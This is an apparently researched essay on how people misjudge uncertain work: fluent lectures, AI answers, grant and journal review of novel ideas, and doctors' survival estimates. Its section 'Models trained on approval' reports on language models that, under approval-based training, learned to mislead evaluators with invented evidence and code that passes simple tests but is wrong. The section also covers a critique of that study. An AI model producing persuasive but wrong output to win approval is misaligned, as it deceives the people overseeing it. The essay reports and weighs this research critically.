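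Listeners who use the confidence heuristic treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Suppose two advisers are each right about half of their claims. The first says "I'm sure" about 80% of her correct claims and 20% of her wrong ones, so a claim she is sure of has an 80% chance of being correct. The second says it about 95% of his claims, right or wrong, so his confidence doesn't help a listener tell which are correct. At a first meeting, the listener can't tell whose confidence is informative. After 20 claims with known results, the first adviser has been right on about 8 of the 10 she was sure of, and the second on about half of his 19. The listener can then discount the second adviser's confidence. But if the claims concern results five years away, the listener may have to choose an adviser before either has a record.

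### Lectures that felt more useful than they were

When students estimate how much they learned from a lecture, they are judging progress, and a test can soon check their estimate. *Effects of Lecture Fluency and Instructor Experience on Students' Judgments of Learning* (Carpenter, Northern and colleagues, 2020) defines lecture fluency as how smooth, confident and polished the delivery is. In two laboratory experiments, students watched a lecturer who spoke either fluently or haltingly. In both, they rated the fluent lecturer as better prepared and more effective, and in the first they also believed they had learned more from the fluent version. They didn't learn significantly more from it in either experiment.

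In the second, students could study the script of the lecture. They formed a better impression of the fluent lecture, but fluency had no significant effect on how long they spent on the script. This is some evidence against the last step of the mechanism, in which fluency makes people stop looking.

Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found the same difference between perceived and actual learning in online lectures. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, reports a similar result. Difficulty can mislead students in the opposite direction. In large introductory physics courses, researchers randomly assigned students to either active classes or lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors, with the same content and handouts. Students learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned less. A university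 that rewarded teachers for how much students felt they had learned would therefore encourage lecturing over active classes.

Researchers disagree about how far laboratory results on fluency apply to real studying. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016) doubts that highly contrived changes in how easy material is to perceive affect how well people study, and recommends research on realistic differences, such as those between lecturers. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* studied such differences in an actual course. But a lecturer who speaks smoothly may also have organised the material better, in which case students are right to think they learned more.

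The laboratory experiments avoid that problem by keeping the content the same. This also removes the usual connection between polish and preparation, so whenever students rely on polish, it counts as a mistake. The experiments are good evidence that delivery can mislead people, but they can't show how often it does in ordinary courses.

### Longer answers and surer words

Language models can produce long, fluent explanations whether or not their answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely language models' answers were to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which have all since been superseded. Participants saw each answer with an explanation but not the probability the model had assigned to it.

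People's pairwise accuracy was about 0.59 to 0.60 when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations didn't convey it. People were also overconfident in the answers to multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Other versions contained only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the statement. But their pairwise accuracy averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the statement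 alone. The data favour no difference between these two conditions by about four to one.

People were much more confident in the model's answers when the wording sounded more certain. The wording was uninformative by design, because the researchers showed each question with low, medium and high certainty regardless of the model's confidence. They then simulated a system whose wording reflects its confidence by keeping only the responses where the two matched. People's calibration and discrimination both improved, so they can use expressions of certainty well when those are informative.

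Knowing an answer was doubtful didn't help people find a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. A reviewer who only has to approve or reject a piece of work may still benefit from knowing the work is doubtful, because she can reject it or ask for more evidence without knowing how to fix it.

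### Wrong answers from the first chatbots

Programmers had the same problem soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, with answers people had written on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of 517 ChatGPT answers, 52% contained errors. Twelve programmers then compared pairs of answers and failed to recognise incorrect ones 39% of the time. They preferred the ChatGPT answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

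When asked why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 programmers mentioned ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations. Good style made some wrong answers acceptable to them, but the programmers still preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct on average.

The more confident answers were sometimes less careful. ChatGPT's answers included phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", while human answers more often included warnings about side effects. A programmer who cares how the code will work next year needs those warnings, even though they make an answer sound less sure.

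### Models trained on approval

Training can make a cue less reliable by rewarding whatever persuades the judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small language models, one that answered questions about a long passage and one that wrote programs. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained to predict either people's verdicts on such answers or their general preferences between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests, which the researchers used as a stand-in for human approval.

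People then judged answers the models gave before and after this training. For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Judgments that were wrong, before → after |
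|---|---|---|
| Passages, predicted verdicts | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Passages, general preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Each question about a passage had two possible answers, so 59% wrong is worse than tossing a coin.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The incorrect programs became more complicated and harder to read, but they often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, and the reward had favoured programs that pass simple tests. On the passages, the trained models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.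 The models seem to have learned to produce whichever cue the judges relied on, and good style was only one of those cues.

Researchers dispute whether ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the model was given only about the first tenth of a typical passage. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the shortened text. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score an answer only on how convincing it sounded. The trained models learned to choose the same option almost every time and invent support for it.

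When Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages and replaced the original language model with a newer one, accuracy in the general-preferences set-up rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the other two set-ups or the human judgments. They suggest that length limits may also explain the unreadable programs, since the model could write only short ones.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that cutting long texts is common in training, and that a reward model without the passage resembles a person who has no time to check it. The second point has some force, because a passage of 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) takes roughly 15 minutes to read and the evaluators had three. But most developers would try to give a model enough of the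 text to answer the question, so the experiment is weak evidence that standard training makes models misleading. It is better evidence about the evaluators, who approved many more wrong answers from models whose training had rewarded sounding right.

### When explanations help

More recent studies suggest that explanations can inform people as well as persuade them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model since superseded. Half the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

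| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Explanation of why it is right | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Summary of that text | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues describe the reasoning text and the one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative", but their figures are more favorable than that. The full reasoning text led people to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, and it helped them tell the two apart as well as the arguments for and against did. The arguments for and against produced the fewest false acceptances, which matters if approving a wrong answer is harmful. But each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments. The gap between the acceptance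 rates for right and wrong answers rose from 6 to 21 points, which is only about 1.5 times the standard error of that increase, so the study is too small to rank the formats.

After judging an answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them see how the AI reached it. Those who saw the full reasoning text accepted 87% of answers when they found the text helpful and 36% when they didn't. The reported figures imply that about 55% of the answers in the first group were right, compared with 44% in the second. Feeling helped was therefore a weak sign of a right answer. In terms of the lens model, people gave this cue too much weight, though some may have called the text helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

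In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students compared several AI models' answers to problems about digital circuits. On seven questions where no model matched the official solution, students judged an incorrect answer to be correct 68% of the time. The paper attributes this to plausible explanations, but students who were asked which model was right may have assumed that one of them was. To measure the effect of plausibility, a study would need to compare these answers with equally wrong but poorly explained ones.

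In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something. Explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If most of the explanations were correct, the volunteers could have gained this much by simply believing them. Believing a reliable model would be sensible, but it doesn't mean the volunteers could recognise a bad explanation. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their study wrong so that participants would not benefit from believing everything.

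Presentation also matters less when people can easily check the answer. *ReTrace* (2025) compared ways of displaying a model's reasoning on easy questions with clear answers, and people made the correct judgment in 16 or 17 of 18 cases with every display. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they already knew the answer judged 80% of unexplained answers correctly, compared with about 47% for those who didn't.

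### Finished answers and unfinished work

All of these studies of AI output concern finished answers, which are right or wrong when the judge sees them. There is much less evidence about individual steps. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences matter in a model's reasoning on simple mathematics problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time, had the model regenerate a later sentence, and noted whether its meaning changed. They then asked 80 people to pick, from four candidates, the sentence whose removal had changed the later one.

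Readers picked the sentence that mattered 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Even on the questions where at least half the readers agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. In one example, the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which most people would probably skip as filler. Readers naturally look for sentences that state facts or contain calculations, as they would in an argument written by a person.

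This test measures influence rather than long-run value. The models solved all of these problems, so the removed sentences may have changed the wording of the solution without changing its chance of success. A reader who failed the test might still be able to tell a promising half-solution from a hopeless one.

People did better in *GPO* (2025), which describes a method for training models on the most critical step of a solution. Fifty students saw four steps from each of five solutions and chose the most critical. On average, 66% picked the step that the method had identified, with a range of 44% to 88% across the solutions. The other three steps were chosen at random, though, and many steps in a solution are routine, so the students may only have had to notice which step wasn't routine. Their task also concerned the final answer, while Levy and colleagues asked about the next sentences.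 This difference probably explains part of the gap between 66% and 29%.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to measuring progress, but its judges are AI models. They estimate how much a step changes the share of continuations that end at the same answer as the original solution. If that answer is wrong, a step that makes it inevitable still gets a high score. The score therefore measures a step's importance, which matches progress only when the original answer is right.

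The results on finished answers probably apply at least partly to unfinished work. A half-written proof can be as easy to read as a complete one, and its judge has fewer ways to resist that impression. Nobody can run a design that exists only as a proposal, as Kabir and colleagues' programmers could run the code. On the other hand, a single line of algebra leaves little room for polish, and a supervisor who sees the next few steps can revise her opinion of the first. The lecture experiments come closest to testing foresight, because students judged their learning before the test results existed, but those results came soon and concerned only the students' own learning.

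Researchers could test how polish affects judgments of unfinished work by giving the same step, in plain and polished wording, to both judges and a solver. They would need the solver's success rates because a clearer explanation may help the next engineer finish the job, in which case judges are right to score it higher.

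## How evaluators treat novel proposals

People tend to trust what feels familiar, so reviewers may give an unfamiliar proposal a lower score even if it is clearly written. Many scientists suspect that funders reject bold ideas for this reason. Researchers can check whether novel proposals get lower scores, but a lower score is a mistake only if the work later turns out better than the score implied, and many new ideas fail.

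### Counting unusual combinations

Researchers comparing large numbers of proposals or papers usually treat novelty as an unusual combination of existing knowledge. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) measured novelty using the standard subject terms that librarians attach to medical papers. A librarian gave each proposal about 12 terms on average, and a proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs of terms. A proposal's novelty is the share of its pairs that no earlier paper in PubMed, a large database of medical research, had combined.

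Other measures use the journals in a paper's reference list. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together:

novelty = Σ over new pairs (1 − similarity of the two journals)

Two journals are similar if papers often cite each of them alongside the same other journals. Of the papers published in 2001, 89% cited no new pair of journals and scored zero.

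Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, measured how rare each pair is, whether or not it is new:

z = (times papers cited the pair together − times expected by chance) / standard deviation of the chance count

They then ranked each paper's pairs from most unusual to most common. The pair 10% of the way down the list gives the paper's novelty, and the middle pair gives its conventionality. A paper can score high on both if its reference list is mostly ordinary but includes a few unusual pairs.

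These measures can disagree about the same paper. Wang and colleagues give the example of a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, which combined an automatic tissue slicer with an electron microscope and later helped researchers map connections in the brain. The paper cites 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, enough to put it in the top 1% of its field for novelty. But all nine involve one journal, *Nature Materials*, so without it the score would have been zero. Teplitskiy and colleagues' measure uses the pair 10% of the way down the list, which would be about the 17th most unusual here, so the nine new pairs would hardly affect the score if the other 162 were common.

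*The field factor*, a 2026 paper on industry's role in science, distinguishes two dimensions of novelty: how broadly research combines ideas and how distant those ideas are. It proposes that more industry involvement could increase breadth while reducing distance.

Reviewers can judge the idea itself, which is impossible by counting references, but they can also reward ideas that only sound new. In a study by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but that lead disappeared after researchers carried out the ideas.

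### Random reviewers for 150 proposals

Boudreau and colleagues studied a grant competition at a US medical school. Researchers submitted 150 proposals, about six pages each, on diseases of the hormone system. The 12 winners each received $2,500 and a better chance at a share of $1 million in later grants. Of the 142 reviewers, about a third had published on these diseases, a third had only worked with someone who had, and a third had no link to the field.

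Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or what the other reviewers thought. About 14 reviewers scored each proposal. The table shows how scores varied with novelty and with the distance between a proposal's subject terms and those of the reviewer's own papers.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
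| Reviewers who had never published on these diseases, against those who had | +0.37 | 0.12 |
| Most distant reviewer against the closest | +0.86 | 0.33 |
| Most novel proposal against the least novel | −2.67 | 0.64 |

Reviewers who knew more about a proposal's topic gave it lower scores. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so the difference can't be due to experts receiving worse ones. If a funder sends one proposal to a close expert and another to a distant one, the second proposal may therefore have an advantage of nearly a point.

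The novelty figure comes from a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. Scores rose with novelty at low levels, and only roughly the most novel fifth of proposals lost marks. The evidence for this penalty is also weaker, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues therefore had to adjust for the topic, the author's record, and features such as the proposal's length and number of references. They had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. With 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores cover about 50 proposals, of which perhaps ten were in the most novel fifth. A few weak proposals among those ten could account for much of the penalty.

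Experts may be harsher because they notice more flaws. Boudreau and colleagues also ranked the proposals by the scores of their closest reviewers instead of by the average of all their reviewers. This moved a proposal by 32 places on average, compared with 50 if the 150 proposals were shuffled at random. The shift isn't evidence of a large effect of expertise, because reviewers disagreed so much that ranking each proposal by any one of its reviewers would have moved it by roughly 34 places. Differences between proposals explained only about a fifth of the variation in scores, after allowing for chance.

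Other evidence gives the experts some support. When Boudreau and colleagues removed part of the noise from the experts' ranking, that ranking differed more from the average ranking, but only among the best proposals. The researchers take this as a sign that experts see subtle differences between strong proposals. But nobody measured how the projects turned out, so those differences may not have mattered.

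Li, in a study that Boudreau and colleagues discuss, found that closeness had the opposite effect on NIH committees, which were more likely to fund applicants who had cited their members. The committees' decisions about these applicants also matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely, which suggests that they both liked the work more and knew it better. Unlike the medical school's reviewers, the committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together.

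### Low scores carry more weight

Discussion may lower scores more than it raises them. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues report experiments in two grant competitions, where 369 reviewers scored 97 medical proposals. The researchers then showed most reviewers invented scores, attributed them to other experts, and let the reviewers revise their own. On average, reviewers who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.73 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.46.

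The comparison isn't quite fair, because a reviewer who has given a proposal 8 out of 9 can't be shown much higher scores, and one who has given it 2 can't be shown much lower ones. In the 430 cases where the first score was in the middle and the reviewer could have been shown either higher or lower scores, reviewers cut their scores by an average of 0.67 after seeing lower ones and raised them by an average of 0.51 after seeing higher ones. That gap is about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The gap was wider when Lane and colleagues compared the same reviewers' reactions to different proposals. Low scores probably do carry more weight, but how much more is uncertain.

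Showing reviewers each other's scores could hurt proposals that divide opinion. Suppose two reviewers give a bold proposal 9 and 3, and both give a safe one 6, so each proposal averages 6. If the reviewers then see each other's scores and adjust their own by the average amounts, the 9 falls to 8.27 and the 3 rises to 3.46. The bold proposal now averages 5.87 and ranks below the safe one.

Lane and colleagues also looked at 160 cases in which the invented scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. In these, 40 scores fell, 14 rose and 106 stayed the same. Four of the ten winners in one competition would have lost their awards, as would two of the five in the other. But this subset had only about two reviews per proposal, so a single changed score could easily change a proposal's rank. The effect would probably be smaller on a panel of seven or nine reviewers.

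Shared scores make funders more conservative only if reviewers disagree more about novel proposals than about others. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so agencies that fund by average score tend to reject them. However, Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement about novel proposals than about others, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found the same for journal manuscripts. The experiments by Lane and colleagues are good evidence that criticism sways reviewers more than praise does, but only indirect evidence of a penalty for novelty, because the researchers didn't measure how risky the projects were or follow their results.

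### Citations that arrive late

If reviewers underrate novel work, that work should later do better than its initial reception suggests. Wang and colleagues followed about 660,000 papers from 2001 and found that highly novel ones were more likely to end up among the most cited 1% of their field and year. The researchers' summary on Social Science Space puts the odds 40% higher than for comparable papers with no new combinations. Yet according to LSE's *Bias against novelty in science*, the novel papers had appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles.

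Novel papers also took longer to be recognized. VoxEU reports that highly novel papers were less likely to be top-cited in the first three years and more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. Denk and Horstmann's paper reached the top 1% in biology eight years after publication. The extra citations came mainly from other fields, so a specialist reviewer might never have met the people who would find a novel paper useful. An agency that judged its grants by citations after two years would conclude that its most novel projects had done poorly.

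The advantage is still small for anyone judging a single proposal. Raising a 1% chance by 40% makes it about 1.4%, so more than 98% of highly novel papers didn't become top-cited, and a reviewer who expects a novel project to miss the top 1% will nearly always be right. Novel papers were also more likely to have very little impact.

The advantage also doesn't show that novel work is better on average. Suppose the impact of both ordinary and novel papers is normally distributed, but novel papers average 0.1 standard deviations lower and their spread is 10% wider. About 1.4% of novel papers would still pass the mark that 1% of ordinary papers reach. Reviewers who gave novel papers slightly lower scores would be right about the average, but a funder who mainly wanted breakthroughs should still prefer novel papers.

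Wang and colleagues' definition of novelty may also favour successful papers. To exclude trivial combinations, they counted a new pair of journals only if another paper reused it within three years. Reviewers can't know this in advance, and the rule drops some new combinations that led nowhere. Wang and colleagues checked whether this choice affected their main results, but other measures of novelty have given different answers. They cite research by Azoulay and colleagues, based on unusual pairs of medical subject terms, in which more novel papers drew citations from a wider range of fields but received fewer in total. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' data, novel papers had more citations after one year, but those with five years of data had fewer. The five-year result changed with the adjustments. This pattern is almost the reverse of delayed recognition, but it concerns average citations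 rather than the top 1%, so both findings could be true.

### The 14 papers that three journals missed

Published papers can't show what happened to the work that reviewers turned down. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* or *Annals of Internal Medicine*, three of the most prestigious journals in medicine. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports that the journals accepted 62 of the 1,008 manuscripts and that editors rejected 722 without sending them to reviewers. Other journals eventually published 757 of the 946 rejected manuscripts.

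The three journals had rejected all 14 of the manuscripts that later became the most cited, 12 of them without review. But they accepted so few manuscripts that chance alone could explain this. If they had picked 62 of the 819 published manuscripts at random, they would have caught one of the 14 on average, and missed all of them about a third of the time. The result gives no sign that editors could spot the biggest successes, but it isn't strong evidence that they were biased against them. Some of the 14 may also have suited a specialist journal better.

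On average, the editors chose well. PNAS's *In This Issue* (2015) reports that the manuscripts they rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* similarly found that papers published elsewhere after a rejection received only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally took them. Acceptance itself may explain part of the editors' success, since a paper in *The Lancet* attracts more readers than the same paper in a small journal. But it can't explain why the rejected papers did worse than other papers in the same journal.

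Siler and colleagues suggest that methods that raise the average quality of published research may also increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. Their data are better evidence of that risk for outstanding work than for unconventional work, because a highly cited paper needn't be novel. For example, many doctors may cite a large trial of a familiar drug.

### Journals that prefer novel papers

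Teplitskiy and colleagues examined whether journals penalise novelty, using about 27,000 submissions to two life-science journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 47 physics journals. The most novel fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, against an average of 32%. The most conventional fifth had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional, so editors most favoured new combinations when they appeared alongside many familiar ones. At *Cell*, however, conventional papers did worse.

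Editors favored novel papers more clearly than reviewers did. Across the journals with reviewer data, reviewers' recommendations were not strongly related to novelty, though physics reviewers were 5.8 points more likely to recommend the most novel fifth of papers than the least novel fifth. At *Cell*, editors accepted the most novel fifth 18.1 points more often than the least novel, even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic. However, papers that cited many different journals relative to the length of their reference lists were generally less successful.

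The main weakness of this evidence is that many rejected papers are missing. Teplitskiy and colleagues usually had to find a paper's published version to measure its novelty, and they couldn't find one for 46% of the manuscripts that *Cell* had rejected. Suppose journals accept 30 of every 100 papers, whether novel or ordinary. If researchers can trace 40 of the 70 rejected novel papers but 50 of the 70 rejected ordinary ones, the acceptance rates will appear to be 43% and 38%. That false gap is almost as large as the 5.9-point gap in the real study. Teplitskiy and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely to be severe. They had the original manuscripts for 2,778 submissions to *Cell*, and among these too, more novel ones were more likely to be accepted.

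### Before and after the results

The simplest explanation for the difference between the grant and journal evidence is that a finished paper has results. Teplitskiy and colleagues draw on a model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which unbiased reviewers can reject a surprising idea as a proposal and welcome it as a paper. Suppose a reviewer thinks a surprising hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, so a proposal to test it looks likely to fail. If the study then produces a result that is 20 times more likely if the hypothesis is true, the odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. The same result would raise an expected hypothesis from 80% to 99%. The surprising paper changes the reviewer's mind far more, which makes it more interesting to publish, but its author had no result to show the reviewer at the proposal stage.

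Reviewers may also carry habits from judging finished papers into judging proposals. Lane and colleagues point out that a finished paper already demonstrates its strengths, so a reviewer can concentrate on its weaknesses. A proposal's strengths are still uncertain, and a reviewer who looks only for weaknesses may never consider how good the result could be.

A general distrust of creative ideas fits the evidence less well, since it should make people reject novel papers too. Self-interest doesn't explain the grant scores either, because reviewers protecting their own work should have been hardest on novel proposals close to it, and Boudreau and colleagues found that closeness made no difference to the novelty penalty. Simple lack of expertise is also an unlikely cause, because the reviewers who knew least about a topic gave higher scores. However, a very novel proposal may go beyond what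 even the closest expert knows, and Boudreau and colleagues think experts misjudge such work by applying their existing knowledge to it.

Uncertainty alone should make scores more scattered rather than lower, but the scores for novel proposals weren't more scattered. A dislike of uncertainty could lead reviewers to mark novel proposals down, but it should also lead them to mark down unfamiliar topics, which they scored higher. Perhaps they treat a topic they don't know differently from a question nobody can answer yet. Boudreau and colleagues also can't rule out that the most novel proposals were simply worse on average.

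## Medical prognosis and statistical rules against expert judgment

A funder that rejects a novel proposal rarely learns what the work would have achieved. By contrast, when a doctor estimates how long a patient will live, the date of death eventually shows how accurate the estimate was, and nobody has to rate the outcome. Medicine and psychology have also supplied most of the evidence in a long debate about whether a simple formula can do better than an expert.

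### Estimates for hospice patients

Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to one of five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. They obtained estimates from 343 doctors for 468 patients and later learned when each patient died. The doctors were talking to researchers, not patients, so they had little reason to soften the news.

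The median patient lived 24 days, but the median estimate was 77. Christakis and Lamont counted an estimate as accurate if the patient lived between two-thirds and four-thirds of the estimated time, which is 40 to 80 days for an estimate of 60. By that standard, 20% of the estimates were accurate, 63% were too long and 17% were too short. Even when they allowed estimates from half to twice the actual survival, only 34% were accurate.

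On average, the estimates were 5.3 times the actual survival. This figure exaggerates the typical error, because a patient who dies after three days instead of the expected 60 contributes a ratio of 20. The median estimate was only 3.2 times the median survival. But Christakis and Lamont had to leave out 66 patients who died before the researchers could reach the doctor, and the doctors had probably badly overestimated how long many of these patients would live.

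The doctors' errors also varied so much from patient to patient that halving every estimate to offset their optimism would have improved accuracy only marginally, as Colin Murray Parkes notes in a commentary published with the study. The correlation between estimated and actual survival was 0.28. The narrow range of expected survival probably lowered it, since American hospices take patients whom doctors expect to live six months or less. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* summarises a later study of 2,036 Japanese cancer patients, in which only 35% of estimates were accurate by the same one-third margin, but the rank correlation was 0.69. If the two rankings are related as they would be for normally distributed quantities, the doctors put about 75% of pairs of patients in the right order. Like the students forecasting their theses, they predicted the order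 of events much better than the timing.

Doctors who had known their patients longer made more errors. With each extra year, the odds of an overly pessimistic estimate rather than an accurate one rose by 12%. Christakis and Lamont suggest that doctors with less contact may be more accurate because they are less personally invested in the outcome. But attachment to a patient should make a doctor too optimistic, and the 12% figure is for estimates that were too pessimistic. They also tested many characteristics of doctors and patients at once, so one or two could look important by chance. A later British study found no effect of how long clinicians had known the patient, and nurses who had assessed the patient in the past 24 hours were more accurate than those who hadn't. There is therefore only weak evidence for preferring the estimate of a doctor who doesn't know the patient.

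### Asking the question differently

*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) compared 42 studies, including the British one. When clinicians chose from a list of periods, such as "days", "weeks" or "months", they were right between 23% and 78% of the time, depending on the study. The number of options doesn't explain this range. In one study, two highly experienced cancer doctors only had to say whether patients would live more or less than four weeks, and they were right 32% of the time. Doctors can do worse than a coin toss if most patients die early and the doctors expect most to live longer.

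Doctors' open-ended estimates of survival were usually too long. The largest underestimate in the review, 86 days, is probably an error. The review lists a median estimate of 25 days for patients who lived 111 days, yet it describes the same doctors as too optimistic. That description would fit if the estimate was 25 weeks.

Clinicians did somewhat better when asked for probabilities. In three studies of whether patients would live six months, the clinicians' pairwise accuracy was 0.74 to 0.78. A study of 39 patients found 0.75 for survival to three months but only 0.57 for survival to one year, so doctors' accuracy may fall quickly as the forecast period lengthens. No profession was consistently the most accurate, and seven of the 17 studies that compared groups found no difference. Christakis and Lamont found fewer errors among the most experienced quarter of their doctors, and another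 study in the review found that more experienced oncologists were more accurate, but several others found that experience made no difference.

Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, found that the oncologists they studied were well calibrated. For each of 102 patients with incurable cancer, the oncologists estimated how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. About 10% of the patients died sooner than the worst-case (90%) estimate, which is the share expected if the estimates were well calibrated. With 102 patients, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 17%, but even 17% is far better than the result for the students, half of whom missed their worst-case dates. Asking about similar patients may have helped, because it made the doctors think about a group instead of the one patient in front of them. These patients were also much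 less ill, with a median survival of 12 months.

### The surprise question

Many clinicians ask themselves whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year, rather than estimating survival. A "no" may lead to a referral for palliative care. In *How accurate is the 'Surprise Question' at identifying patients*, White, Kupeli and colleagues (2017) collected 25,718 answers about periods from a week to a year. Clinicians were right 82% of the time. But only 16% of the patients died within the period, so someone who always expected survival would have been right 84% of the time.

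Even so, the answers were informative. About 46% of the patients whose deaths wouldn't have surprised the clinician died within the period, compared with 6% of the others. Kappa for the combined answers is 0.45. Counting every survivor in the first group as an error is also rather harsh, since a doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of dying might not be surprised by the death.

Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, pooled 56 groups with 68,829 patients. Clinicians said they would not be surprised by the deaths of 69% of the patients who died, and that they would be surprised by the deaths of 69% of those who survived. The usefulness of these answers depends on the base rate. If 100 of 1,000 patients will die, clinicians flag 69 of them with a "not surprised" answer, but also flag 279 who will survive, so only 20% of the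 flagged patients die. If 300 will die, 49% of the flagged patients die.

Clinicians were readier to flag patients as dying where death was common, but seem to have been hardly any better at telling who would die, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that they recognise dying patients more reliably in such groups. Where more than 23% of patients died, clinicians flagged 83% of those who died, but also 44% of the survivors. Where fewer than 14% died, they flagged 62% of those who died and 26% of the survivors.

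### Formulas against experts

In his commentary, Parkes urges doctors to stop guessing and use short checklists that combine symptoms with measures of how active the patient is. Such checklists are a form of mechanical prediction. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) contrast mechanical prediction with the clinical method, in which people think a case over informally and perhaps discuss it. "Clinical" in this sense describes a grant panel's judgments as well as a doctor's.

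Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with a book reviewing studies in which formulas predicted outcomes such as graduate students' success better than trained experts did. In 1979, Dawes wrote in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that he could find no study in which experts had beaten a formula that used the same information. The restriction to the same information matters because experts at work often have information the formula lacks.

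Later reviews found a smaller advantage for statistical rules than this record might suggest. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and judgment did about as well or better in the rest. Across 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, statistical methods were also somewhat more accurate, with a 13% advantage in the most rigorous comparisons. An organisation that already has the data may still prefer the formula when the two are equally accurate, because it costs almost nothing to apply.

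### A doctor and a rule rank five patients

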